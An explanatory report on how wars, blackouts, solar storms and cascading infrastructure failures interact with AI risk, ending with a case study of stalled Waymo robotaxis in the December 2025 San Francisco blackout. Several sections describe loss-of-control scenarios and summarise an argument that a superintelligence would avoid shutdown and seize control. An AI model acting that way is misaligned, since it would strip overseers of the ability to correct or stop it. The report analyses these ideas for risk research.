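# How AI Risk Interacts with War, Climate Shocks, Solar Storms and Other Catastrophes

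## What it means to estimate AI risk in isolation

Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole usually study them one at a time. Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) each have their own specialists and scenarios, and often their own probability estimates. Researchers often distinguish between a global catastrophe, which seriously damages human well-being across the world, and an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. But these threats can overlap. A war or a solar storm could happen while people depend on AI systems, or while companies are building more powerful ones.

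A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe this century may or may not have accounted for a great-power war, meaning a war between the most powerful states. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) reports one such estimate, from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at one in ten over the coming century.

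A number like this can mean two things. It may be an isolated estimate, the probability of AI catastrophe if no other major shock (a sudden disruption from outside the system under study) occurs. Or it may be an all-things-considered estimate, an average over everything that might happen, including war, weighted by likelihood. If war makes AI more dangerous, an isolated estimate understates the danger for the century, while an all-things-considered estimate of 10% implies a risk somewhat below 10% in peacetime and above 10% in wartime. A forecaster may also never have thought about war, in which case it is hard to say what the number measures.

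### Three kinds of AI failure

The term "AI catastrophe" covers quite different events, and a shock will not affect them all in the same way. In a loss of function, an AI service stops or degrades while people depend on it. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do serious harm. In a loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses similar categories. It separates malicious use from malfunctions, which it divides into reliability challenges and loss of control, and adds systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy.

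*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts AI risks by criteria that include whether anyone intended the harm and whether the system succeeded or failed at something. These two distinctions help explain why shocks affect AI risks unevenly. In misuse, someone intends the harm and the system works. In a loss of function, the system fails, usually without anyone intending harm. A loss of control requires a system that works very well at something its operators do not want.

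A blackout that shuts down a data center causes an immediate loss of function, which does more harm than usual because people rely on the service most in an emergency. But the blackout also stops an attacker from using a model that was running there, and a system without electricity cannot escape human control. War could have nearly the opposite effect. The data centers may keep running while motives for misuse multiply, the people who defend networks are busy with other work, and governments press developers to deploy systems early. Whether a shock raises AI risk may therefore depend on the kind of failure.

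### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, defines exposure as the situation of people and assets in hazard-prone places, and vulnerability as the characteristics that make them susceptible to the hazard's effects. On an icy pavement, the ice is the hazard, and the people who have to walk there are exposed to it. Vulnerability is whatever makes a fall more likely or more damaging, such as worn soles or brittle bones, so the same ice may bruise a teenager but break an old man's hip.

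Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, carry the terms over to existential risk and write it as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In their short version, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". They define exposure differently, as the interface at which hazard and vulnerability meet. Nobody has units for any of these quantities, so the formula can't be used for calculation, but it does show that a modest hazard can do great harm where vulnerability and exposure are large. For example, a hospital that routes ambulances with an AI service is exposed to that service's failure every day. Dispatchers can ordinarily use the phone during a ten-minute outage, but if an earthquake has jammed the lines, the same outage may kill people. An isolated estimate in effect holds vulnerability and exposure at their ordinary levels.

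Shocks can also change how well an AI system works while it is still running. One cause is distribution shift, in which a system encounters conditions unlike those in its training. For example, a model that predicts a city's electricity demand from ten years of normal weather and normal working weeks may do well until an evacuation empties half the city. Its inputs then fall outside its training data, and it may keep producing forecasts with no sign that they have become worthless. An error rate that developers measured in normal conditions may therefore not hold during a shock. One shock can also shift the inputs of many systems on the same day, so that errors ordinarily scattered over months happen all at once.

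### Four relations between a shock and AI risk

A shock can be related to AI risk in four ways. They are easiest to tell apart by asking what preventing the shock would do to AI risk.

| Relation | How it might come about | If somebody prevents the shock |
|---|---|---|
| The shock raises AI risk | A war pushes developers to skip safety tests | AI risk falls |
| AI raises the risk of the shock | AI-assisted hacking convinces one nuclear power that another is about to strike | One route from AI to disaster closes; AI's other dangers remain |
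| One cause raises both | Rivalry between two states makes war likelier and makes both hurry their AI programs | AI risk stays about where it was, because the rivalry remains |
| The shock lowers AI risk | A war destroys factories that make advanced chips | AI development keeps its pace, and so does the risk |

Several rows can apply to a single event. A war may push AI laboratories to work faster and severely disrupt their chip supply in the same month, and the net effect depends on the size and duration of each change. A shock that only delays dangerous systems, as in the fourth row, lowers the risk only if people use the extra time.

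Risks in the second row are hard to tally. If an AI tool helps to start a nuclear war, specialists in AI risk and nuclear risk may both count the war, or each may leave it to the other. The third row can lead to a different mistake. Someone who notices that AI looks more dangerous in periods of international tension may conclude that war is the cause, when the tension raises both AI risk and the risk of war.

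A single technology can also reduce some risks while increasing others. Liu and his co-authors give the example of AI-enhanced surveillance, which may help authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic. It may also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, and it may destabilize nuclear deterrence by revealing weapons that a state had counted on hiding. The shock that makes an AI failure more likely can also be an earlier AI failure. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) observes that severe malicious use of AI could destabilize society and so make other risks more likely.

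### AI as a risk factor

Most of this literature relies on Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, which is something that raises the chance of a catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account of Ord's definition, something that reduces our ability to respond also qualifies. This matters for shocks because a war could leave every AI system unchanged and still occupy the people who would have dealt with a failure. Public health uses the same idea. Smoking is not a disease, so counting deaths only by disease would miss how many could be prevented by eliminating smoking. The standard example for existential risk is great-power war, which might push states to use weapons of mass destruction or to fund worse ones.

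Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the concept to AI. They hypothesize that AI of the kind that existed in 2022, with no general intelligence and no goals of its own, already raises the probability of other catastrophes. They trace this to AI's effects on who holds power and on what people know.

The power channel begins with rivalry between states, which grows tenser when one side believes the other is winning an AI arms race. If competition between two nuclear powers turns military, a first strike becomes more likely. Rivalry may also tempt states towards biological weapons. The international convention against them has an annual budget of only $1.4 million, by Ord's figure. Developers hurrying to win the race cut corners on safety, and if they are still doing so when somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with at least human-level ability across the board), that system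 may be unaligned. Separately, AI surveillance could lead to a repressive regime that nobody can ever remove, which would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

In the information channel, recommender systems that reward anger and certainty spread false beliefs and polarize voters. A misinformed and polarized public may refuse vaccines in a pandemic or fail to agree that the climate is changing, and its legislature may pass no laws on either problem. For natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, the two authors expect AI to have no significant magnifying effect beyond this general damage to collective decisions. The same reasoning would apply to a solar storm, because AI can't influence the Sun but can affect how much harm a storm does and how well people respond.

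In the paper's combined diagram, tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk, more than any other effect of AI. The paper rightly calls such inferences speculative. The arrows have no strengths attached, and their number depends on how finely one divides the boxes. The evidence is strongest at the start of each path, where effects on surveillance and public debate are documented, and weakens towards the catastrophe at the end. The paper deliberately says little about AI's benefits, so the diagram cannot show whether AI raises or lowers total risk. But it does make a clean separation between "AI risk" and "war risk" hard to defend, because one of its paths runs from AI to rivalry between states and back to AI.

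### Sudden catastrophe or slow accumulation

How much an isolated estimate leaves out depends on what an AI catastrophe would look like. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, typically caused by a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken society over years until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

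A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates the second. AI-made propaganda has wrecked public debate, surveillance has eroded trust in government, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. People no longer believe official information, so they riot instead of cooperating. AI systems face a society-wide distribution shift as markets and rules change around them, so small errors that were once tolerable grow and spread into healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts widen into larger wars.

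In this story AI triggers the final collapse, but the hypothesis also allows for other triggers. Kasirzadeh writes that the weakened system is especially prone to collapse when external events add stress. An extreme solar storm could replace the cyberattack without changing most of the sequence. If catastrophe happens this way, an estimate that assumes no outside shock leaves out one of the most likely triggers.

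Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This answers only part of the objection. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can become global, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that a global crisis would become permanent. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and is a reason for monitoring and simulation, but does not specify where the critical thresholds lie. Without them, it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one in a temporary downturn.

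A more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), goes further. It examines Kasirzadeh's scenario alongside that of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which humans lose influence step by step as AI spreads, and judges such forecasts rather unlikely. It says both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is awkward for anyone studying shocks, because a war or a long power shortage might stop the slow build-up as easily as it might set off the collapse. By contrast, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that slow harms may get too little attention, even if they are real, because a single catastrophic event is easier to picture and talk about. That paper presents its own scenario as an illustration, not as evidence.

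### The view that AI is dangerous enough by itself

Many of the people most worried about AI would regard all this as a distraction. Their argument, which Kasirzadeh associates chiefly with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is roughly that an extremely intelligent system can have almost any goal, and that whatever the goal, it will usually help to have more resources and to avoid being switched off. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to take control, and its advantage over humans would let it succeed. None of these steps depends on the state of the outside world, so on this argument a civilization at peace, with full warehouses and working power grids, would lose to such a system much as one at war would.

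If that is right, shocks have only a secondary effect on the risk. They also cannot raise an estimate much if it is already close to certainty. Liu and colleagues generally want more attention to vulnerability and exposure, but they concede that these hardly matter for a small class of enormous hazards. Their examples are exotic, such as a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable. They also grant that superintelligence would be sufficient for an existential catastrophe, but deny that it is necessary.

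The argument is strongest about what happens once a hostile superintelligence exists. It is weaker on whether anybody builds one, how soon, and how carefully, all of which a shock could affect. Chin notes that nearly all the useful safeguards against a sudden loss of control come early, such as halting development when models come close to automating AI research. A government at war might be unwilling to halt development. Treating shocks as second-order therefore also requires assuming that developers would be about as reckless in peacetime. That is not far-fetched, since Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought in 2022 that companies were arguably already in an arms race, with no war to drive it.

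## How failures spread between systems that depend on each other

Whether a war or a storm reaches an AI system depends largely on what that system needs from other systems, and on which other systems need it. In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) pointed to disruptions such as the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis. They classified the ways one infrastructure can depend on another as physical, cyber, geographic or logical. Penn State World Campus uses the same scheme to teach health care system planning.

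Two infrastructures are physically interdependent if each needs a material product of the other. For example, a railway may deliver coal to a power station that supplies the railway's electricity. A data center is physically dependent on the grid but not interdependent with it, because the grid needs no material product from the data center.

A system has a cyber dependence when it needs information from another system. For example, a grid operator may schedule its power stations using forecasts from an AI service. If that service runs in a data center powered by the same grid, the grid and the service are interdependent, meaning each needs the other.

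Two systems are geographically interdependent when they are close enough together for one event to damage both. The standard example is a power line and a fiber-optic cable that run under the same bridge. Neither affects the other, but an explosion on the bridge would cut both. Two rival AI companies with servers in neighboring buildings share this risk, and a customer who pays for one as a backup to the other may not know it.

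Logical interdependence covers every other kind of link between systems, and these links often involve human decisions. For instance, when gasoline is cheap, more people drive on vacation and highways get crowded. When a popular chatbot goes down, its users may switch to a competitor and overload it, although the two companies share no equipment. Because this category includes whatever the others don't, it groups together very different links. That is a drawback here, because much of what a war does to AI (export bans, emergency budgets, panic) would fall into it.

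### Cascading, escalating and common-cause failures

In 2004 a water pipe broke at a major telecommunications node in Rome. The water knocked out the main power supply and kept the backup generators from starting. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in desks, banks and post offices slowed down, and the city's electricity distributor could no longer monitor or control its network remotely. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) uses the incident to illustrate how dependencies work.

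The spread from the node to the airport was a cascading failure, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. The loss of main and backup power was a common-cause failure, because one event disabled both and neither loss caused the other. If a storm had also blocked the roads that repair crews needed that day, it would have caused an escalating failure, in which one disruption makes a separate one worse or slower to repair. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), power engineers use "cascading failure" more narrowly, for a sequence of component failures that weakens a single power system.

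Cascades and common causes also require different remedies. A second supplier protects against a cascade from the first, but it helps against a common cause only if the same event can't reach both. The Rome generators, for example, were a good defense against a power cut but couldn't protect against a flood.

Stergiopoulos and colleagues calculate the risk at the end of a simple chain of dependencies by multiplying the likelihoods that the failure passes each link, then multiplying the result by the impact of the last failure. For example, a blackout may stop a data center, which may stop an AI service, which may stop a hospital's dispatch system, which may delay ambulances. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance of happening given the one before, the blackout has about a 6% chance of delaying ambulances. Failures therefore tend to stop before the end of a long chain, which fits failure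 statistics drawn from media reports. But multiplying gives the wrong answer if whatever caused the blackout also blocked the ambulances' routes, or if the end of the chain feeds back into its beginning.

### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models what can happen when failures feed back between two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of nodes. A might be a set of power stations and B the computers that control them. Links within each network are random, and every node also has one partner in the other network.

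A node works only if its partner works and if it belongs to its network's giant component, the single connected cluster that holds a sizable share of all the nodes. Nodes stranded outside that cluster fail, as a substation would if no line joined it to the rest of the grid. A cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some event removes a random share of A's nodes, and their partners in B stop working.
2. What is left of A breaks into pieces, and the nodes outside its giant component fail.
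3. The partners of those nodes fail in B. Because B has different wiring, their loss strands other nodes, including some that still had good connections in A.
4. The partners of these nodes fail in A, which breaks A up further. The exchange goes on until a round brings no new failures.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial event, k the average number of links that a node has within its own network, and P the share still working when the cascade ends. If k is the same in both networks and the links are purely random, the paper's equations reduce to one:

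P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

A node has, on average, kP links to nodes that still work. If links are random, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of having none is exp(−kP) and the chance of having at least one is 1 − exp(−kP). This last term is squared because the node needs a working link in its own network and its partner needs one in the other. The factor p accounts for the pair also having to survive the initial event. In a single network, a node needs only one working link, so the term is not squared and the equation is P = p(1 − exp(−kP)).

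Total failure, P = 0, always solves both equations. For a single network there is also a positive solution whenever kp is above 1. For the dependent pair, kp has to reach about 2.455. If nodes have four links on average, a single network keeps a giant component until 75% of its nodes are gone, while the pair collapses once about 39% are gone. (The abstract of the 2009 version has 2.445, but this is a misprint, since the equations give 2.4554. The paper's formula for the critical point also has a plus sign where its own derivation requires a minus.)

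The square also makes the collapse sudden. When P is small, 1 − exp(−kP) is close to kP. In a single network, each node's support therefore shrinks in proportion to the working cluster, which can stabilize at any size down to zero. In the pair, support shrinks with the square of the cluster's size. If the working cluster halves, the chance that a node has support in both networks falls to roughly a quarter, so a small cluster cannot sustain itself. The surviving share is 1.2564/k at the threshold, or about 31% with four links per node, and drops to zero just beyond it.

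With four links per node, an event that removes 35% of the nodes eventually leaves 46% working, but one that removes 40% leaves none. In the 40% case, the working share falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% over the first four rounds. It then drops by only one or two percentage points a round, so an observer might reasonably conclude that the worst was over. After about ten rounds the losses speed up again, and by the fifteenth nothing works. A single network that lost 40% of its nodes would have kept 53% working.

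These figures hold for infinitely large networks. In a finite network, the threshold is less sharp. Near it, the same number of random failures may or may not cause total collapse, depending on which nodes fail.

The paper also shows that a few very well-connected hubs, which help a single network survive random failures, make a pair of dependent networks more vulnerable to them. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and minor damage can cut that node off. For example, a large cloud-computing site may be a hub among computers but draw its power through one vulnerable substation.

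### Partial dependence, backups and distance

Real systems may be less fragile than this, because many of their parts can work alone. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models two networks, A and B, in which some nodes can work without the other network. If every node in B needs a partner in A, and the two networks are equally well connected, the collapse is sudden only when more than about 21% of A's nodes need B. Below that level, the working share of B shrinks smoothly towards zero as the initial damage grows, although failures still pass back and forth between the networks.

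AI and electricity resemble this lopsided case. Every data center needs power, while a grid can presumably run mostly without AI. If the model is roughly right, giving AI services more control of the grid could make failures lead to a sudden collapse instead of a gradual decline, and nobody would notice this change during normal operation. The 21% figure comes from random networks with no geography, so it would be a mistake to use it as a safety limit.

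Geography may remove the safe zone altogether. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) models each network as a lattice, in which nodes link only to their neighbors. A single lattice keeps its giant component until about 41% of the nodes are gone, but a fully dependent pair keeps it only until about 17% are gone. Any dependence between two lattices makes the collapse sudden, both in theory and in simulations with 16 million nodes per network. Most power lines join nearby places, but some run a long way, so a real grid is neither a lattice nor a random network, and it is unclear which result applies better to it.

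A generator or a spare control room makes a dependent node independent, but usually only for a time. Such a buffer (a stock, spare capacity or substitute that keeps a system working for a time after a supply fails) matters mainly because it gives people time for repairs. The network models above run in rounds rather than hours or days, and they don't include repair crews. Stergiopoulos and colleagues include time by having operators estimate, for each dependency, the worst impact of a failure on a scale of one to nine and how long that impact would take to develop, from 15 minutes to more than four weeks. This treats buffers more realistically, but the results depend on how good the operators' guesses are.

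### When more connections help

Links between networks can also prevent failures. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models load as grains of sand that fall on random nodes. A node with more sand than it can hold topples and sheds a grain to each of its neighbors, which may topple in turn. Most of the resulting avalanches are small and a few are enormous, much like blackouts.

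The three researchers joined two networks of 2,000 nodes each and dropped two million grains on them. As the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from almost nothing to about 7.5%, the chance of an avalanche that toppled more than half of a given network fell by about 70%, because the neighboring network absorbed the excess load. With still more links the chance rose again, because avalanches crossed between the networks more easily and each new link increased the load the system could hold.

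Adding some links reduced the largest avalanches within each network, but every added link made the largest avalanches in the combined system slightly larger. When one network had more capacity than the other, the weaker one did best with links on about 5% of its nodes and the stronger one with links on about 30%, because avalanches from the other network did more harm to the weaker one. Brummitt and colleagues also tried the model on maps of two real power grids in the southeastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and just eight lines between them. Extra links again reduced the largest avalanches within a grid. The researchers acknowledge that their sandpile model does not follow the laws of electric circuits.

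This does not contradict Buldyrev and colleagues, because the two models use different kinds of links. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) distinguishes dependency links, through which a node gets something it can't do without, from connectivity links, through which networks complement each other. Real networks usually have both. Two data centers that can take over each other's traffic have a connectivity link, which makes each safer. If neither can start without the same login server, they also share a dependency, and their spare capacity is useless when that server fails. The 2011 paper found that in networks with both types of link, the working share could drop abruptly to a lower level and then decline gradually to zero.

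How well AI services withstand a shock depends on the type of shock as well as on how connected AI is to other systems. A well-connected industry may more easily survive a shock that overloads AI services, because rivals can take on the extra users, but those connections may not help if the shock removes an input that all the providers need.

### From infrastructure to the world system

Wars and financial panics spread through governments and markets as well as cables, and the nodes in those networks are harder to define. In 2013 Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich proposed the name "hyper-risks" for dangers that arise from coupling different kinds of networks, such as energy, food, finance and communications. Helbing's *Global Hyper-Risks, and How to Respond* includes large-scale conflicts, pandemics and failures of information systems among them. Small disturbances or coincidences may set them off,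 even if decision-makers are skilled and do their best. Because no amount of data can make up for bad design, Helbing prefers to redesign the systems with backups that run in parallel.

Helbing also writes that "identical causes may have different effects". The finite networks of Buldyrev and colleagues behave this way near their threshold. Helbing's statement alone seems to give no basis for prediction, but the Buldyrev model specifies where the threshold is.

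In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) focus more on how a crisis builds up. In their account, several stresses combine inside one system until its behavior shifts. Other systems that seem largely separate, such as energy and finance, may shift in similar ways at about the same time, and the resulting larger crisis then spreads quickly around the world. They trace this pattern to the growing scale of human activity, denser connections and declining diversity. Their case studies are the financial-energy and food-energy crises of 2008–2009.

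The word "polycrisis" covers similar ground. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, use it for crises in several global systems that become causally entangled and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. Each crisis needs slow-moving stresses and at least one fast trigger. A heat wave that hits an aging power grid would be a trigger meeting a stress. They describe three pathways by which crises in different systems become connected:

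- Common stresses act on several systems at once, as rivalry between states does when it raises both the risk of war and the risk from AI.
- Domino effects run from one system to the next, as when a war stops chip exports and the shortage then stops AI services.
- Inter-systemic feedbacks run in a circle. A blackout might disable an AI service that grid operators need to restore power.

Domino effects are similar to cascading failures. Common stresses resemble common causes, but they act over years, so there may be time to relieve them. Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) explains how to diagram these connections, using one type of diagram to place stresses, triggers and crises on a timeline and another to show feedback loops.

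Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, combine this work with research on the worst outcomes, which they define roughly as those that kill at least 10% of humanity. They keep the concepts of hazard and vulnerability, which Liu and colleagues had already applied to existential risk, and add amplification and latent risk. Amplification is the process by which a hazard does far more damage than its direct impact. In 2021, for example, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change. For example, if a government cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, stopping the spraying could cause very rapid warming.

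Latent risk may be the more useful addition for AI. A hospital that has used an AI service to dispatch ambulances for ten years may have lost the staff who knew how to do it by phone. The hospital performs better than before on every normal day, and its performance records do not show the risk it has taken on. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue more generally that growing complexity is often irreversible because people lose the equipment and knowledge for older methods.

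Arnscheidt and colleagues also suggest that we should speak of one global catastrophic risk with many contributing factors, rather than a list of separate risks. They offer this only as a heuristic. Taken literally, it would make it partly a matter of classification whether a nuclear war that an AI tool helped to start belongs to AI risk. The suggestion works less well for a hostile superintelligence, which might cause a catastrophe without any other contributing factor.

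### Which of these can be tested

The network models contain claims that could be proved wrong. The frameworks for the world system mostly provide categories, though some also contain claims that could be tested with enough data.

| Work | Claim open to testing | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev and colleagues | Two fully dependent random networks collapse abruptly at kp ≈ 2.455 | Simulations agree closely with the theory |
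| Parshani and colleagues | Weaker dependence makes the collapse gradual | Simulations agree for random networks; lattices behave differently |
| Brummitt and colleagues | A moderate number of links minimizes a network's own large cascades | Simulations, some on maps of real grids |
| Helbing | Coupled systems can fail badly after small disturbances | Too general to test without a specific system and threshold |
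| Homer-Dixon and colleagues | Simultaneous stresses in separate systems produce global crises | Case studies from 2008–2009 |
| Lawrence and colleagues | None that is specific; the three pathways classify connections | Current crises serve as illustrations |
| Arnscheidt and colleagues | Humanity's vulnerability to global catastrophe has been rising | Trends in trade, travel and crop diversity, but no overall measure |

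Agreement with a simulation shows that the mathematics is right, but not whether a power grid or a cloud provider resembles the model. The historical case studies concern real events, but the researchers chose them because a crisis occurred. Testing whether simultaneous stresses lead to global crises would also require counting the years in which energy, food and finance were all under strain and no crisis followed. Homer-Dixon and colleagues leave it to future research to explore their propositions further.

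Classifying a scenario correctly is still somewhat useful, because the forecaster then knows which mistake to look for. In a one-way chain, forecasters usually overestimate the probability of a long sequence of events. When failures share a common cause, forecasters may multiply their probabilities as if they were independent, which makes a joint failure look far too unlikely. When two systems feed back on each other, small past failures may be a poor guide to large ones, because a system can absorb losses of 10%, 20% and 35% and still collapse at 40%.

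To apply Buldyrev and colleagues' equation to AI and electricity, someone would need to know which substations supply which data centers, and which grid operations would stop without those data centers. Maps of these connections are sensitive. Brummitt and colleagues obtained theirs from a federal regulator and had to remove details before publishing their results.

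## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 and the stalled robotaxis

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, began to stop at intersections and in traffic lanes. The blackout was a modest emergency, but it is unusually well documented because state regulators sent written questions to the companies and the city. It is also a rare case of one shock disrupting hundreds of AI systems in a single evening.

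### From noon to 8:24 p.m.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and reported no notable problems with them for several hours. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes an earlier incident. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it to make room for more crews.

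At about 3 p.m. Waymo's facilities lost power, and the company began returning some cars to their depot. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for human help rose far above normal. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. firefighters left for another fire, near Grant Avenue. The first unit got there in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked a second one.

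Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked fire truck at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. But reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., and Mawakana did not write that all the locations were clear until 8:24 p.m. Waymo resumed service in most areas the next day.

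### How many cars stopped

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. 829 Waymo cars entered the area, so the average car stopped about twice. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later confused stops with cars when it described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some stops were unrelated to dark signals, since a car stuck in an ordinary traffic jam could also count.

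After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which the transportation authority counted at least 63. Some of those cars were already parked out of the way.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city thinks it missed many incidents, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also concedes that it can't easily separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout, which would have jammed the streets anyway. The three blocked emergency crews are better evidence, because dispatch records give the times and places.

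Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to disclose the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later Waymo released the number, 1,593, but it has kept the locations and durations confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of the stops obstructed anyone.

### Why the cars waited for a person

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car might also request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff answer specific questions but don't steer the car, and its software can accept or reject their advice.

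The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, over four for every long stop. But the blackout caused many cars to send confirmation requests at about the same time. Remote staff fell behind, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections until somebody answered.

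Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported an early theory that the blackout had cut the cellular links between Waymo's cars and its remote staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considered this theory and also speculated that the cars might have rejected all the advice they received, or that a badly managed queue had made the delays compound. Waymo's later account supports the explanation of Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the incident an "operational management failure", meaning that the company couldn't help so many cars at once.

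Overload is probably the main explanation, although most of the evidence comes from Waymo. Overload can't explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before requests surged.

Whatever the exact mix of causes, the robotaxis stopped functioning properly but remained under human control. The record contains no evidence that they resisted correction or acted against their operators' intentions. They stopped because Waymo had designed them to wait for a person, and they returned to base or pulled over when the company recalled them. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the blackout about whether a more capable AI system would accept human correction in an emergency.

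### A queue with invented numbers

How quickly such a backlog grows depends on how often cars need help and how long each request takes. Waymo has not published either figure for that evening. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. All the numbers in the following example are therefore invented.

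Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and 20 remote workers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day the cars send 10 a minute, and a worker is nearly always free. Then a blackout makes every moving car send a request once every 10 minutes, for a total of 80 a minute. The backlog at first grows by 40 cars a minute.

The queue can't keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car doesn't reach another dark signal. After 10 minutes, about 250 cars are waiting. The queue levels off at 400 cars, half the fleet, when the 400 still driving send the 40 requests a minute that the staff can answer. Each stopped car then waits about 10 minutes for an answer.

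| Invented situation | Requests per minute with all cars moving | Staff capacity per minute | Cars waiting once the queue levels off | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 40 | Almost none | Seconds |
| Small blackout | 50 | 40 | 160 | 4 minutes |
| Large blackout | 80 | 40 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Large blackout, each request takes 45 seconds | 80 | 27 | 533 | 20 minutes |

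The last row accounts for harder questions. A worker may need longer to judge a crowded intersection with no lights, so the same event can increase the number of requests and reduce how many workers can handle. Smith also noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, which the example leaves out. Answering requests in the order they arrive may then accomplish little, because the car that asked first may be stuck behind one that asked later.

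Below 40 requests a minute, customers would hardly notice rising demand. This may be why Waymo's cars coped for hours before the trouble became obvious. The example also supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. If the company stops taking new trips when 50 cars are waiting, staff can clear the queue in a minute or two, but with 400 waiting they need at least 10 minutes, even if no more requests come in.

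### Human oversight sized for normal days

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on a normal day, because the cars' problems are mostly unrelated. In the invented city, if 800 cars send an average of 10 requests a minute independently of one another, they will send more than 40 in the same minute only about once in ten million years. By this calculation, 20 workers would be more than enough. But the calculation doesn't apply in a blackout, which causes many cars to send requests at the same time.

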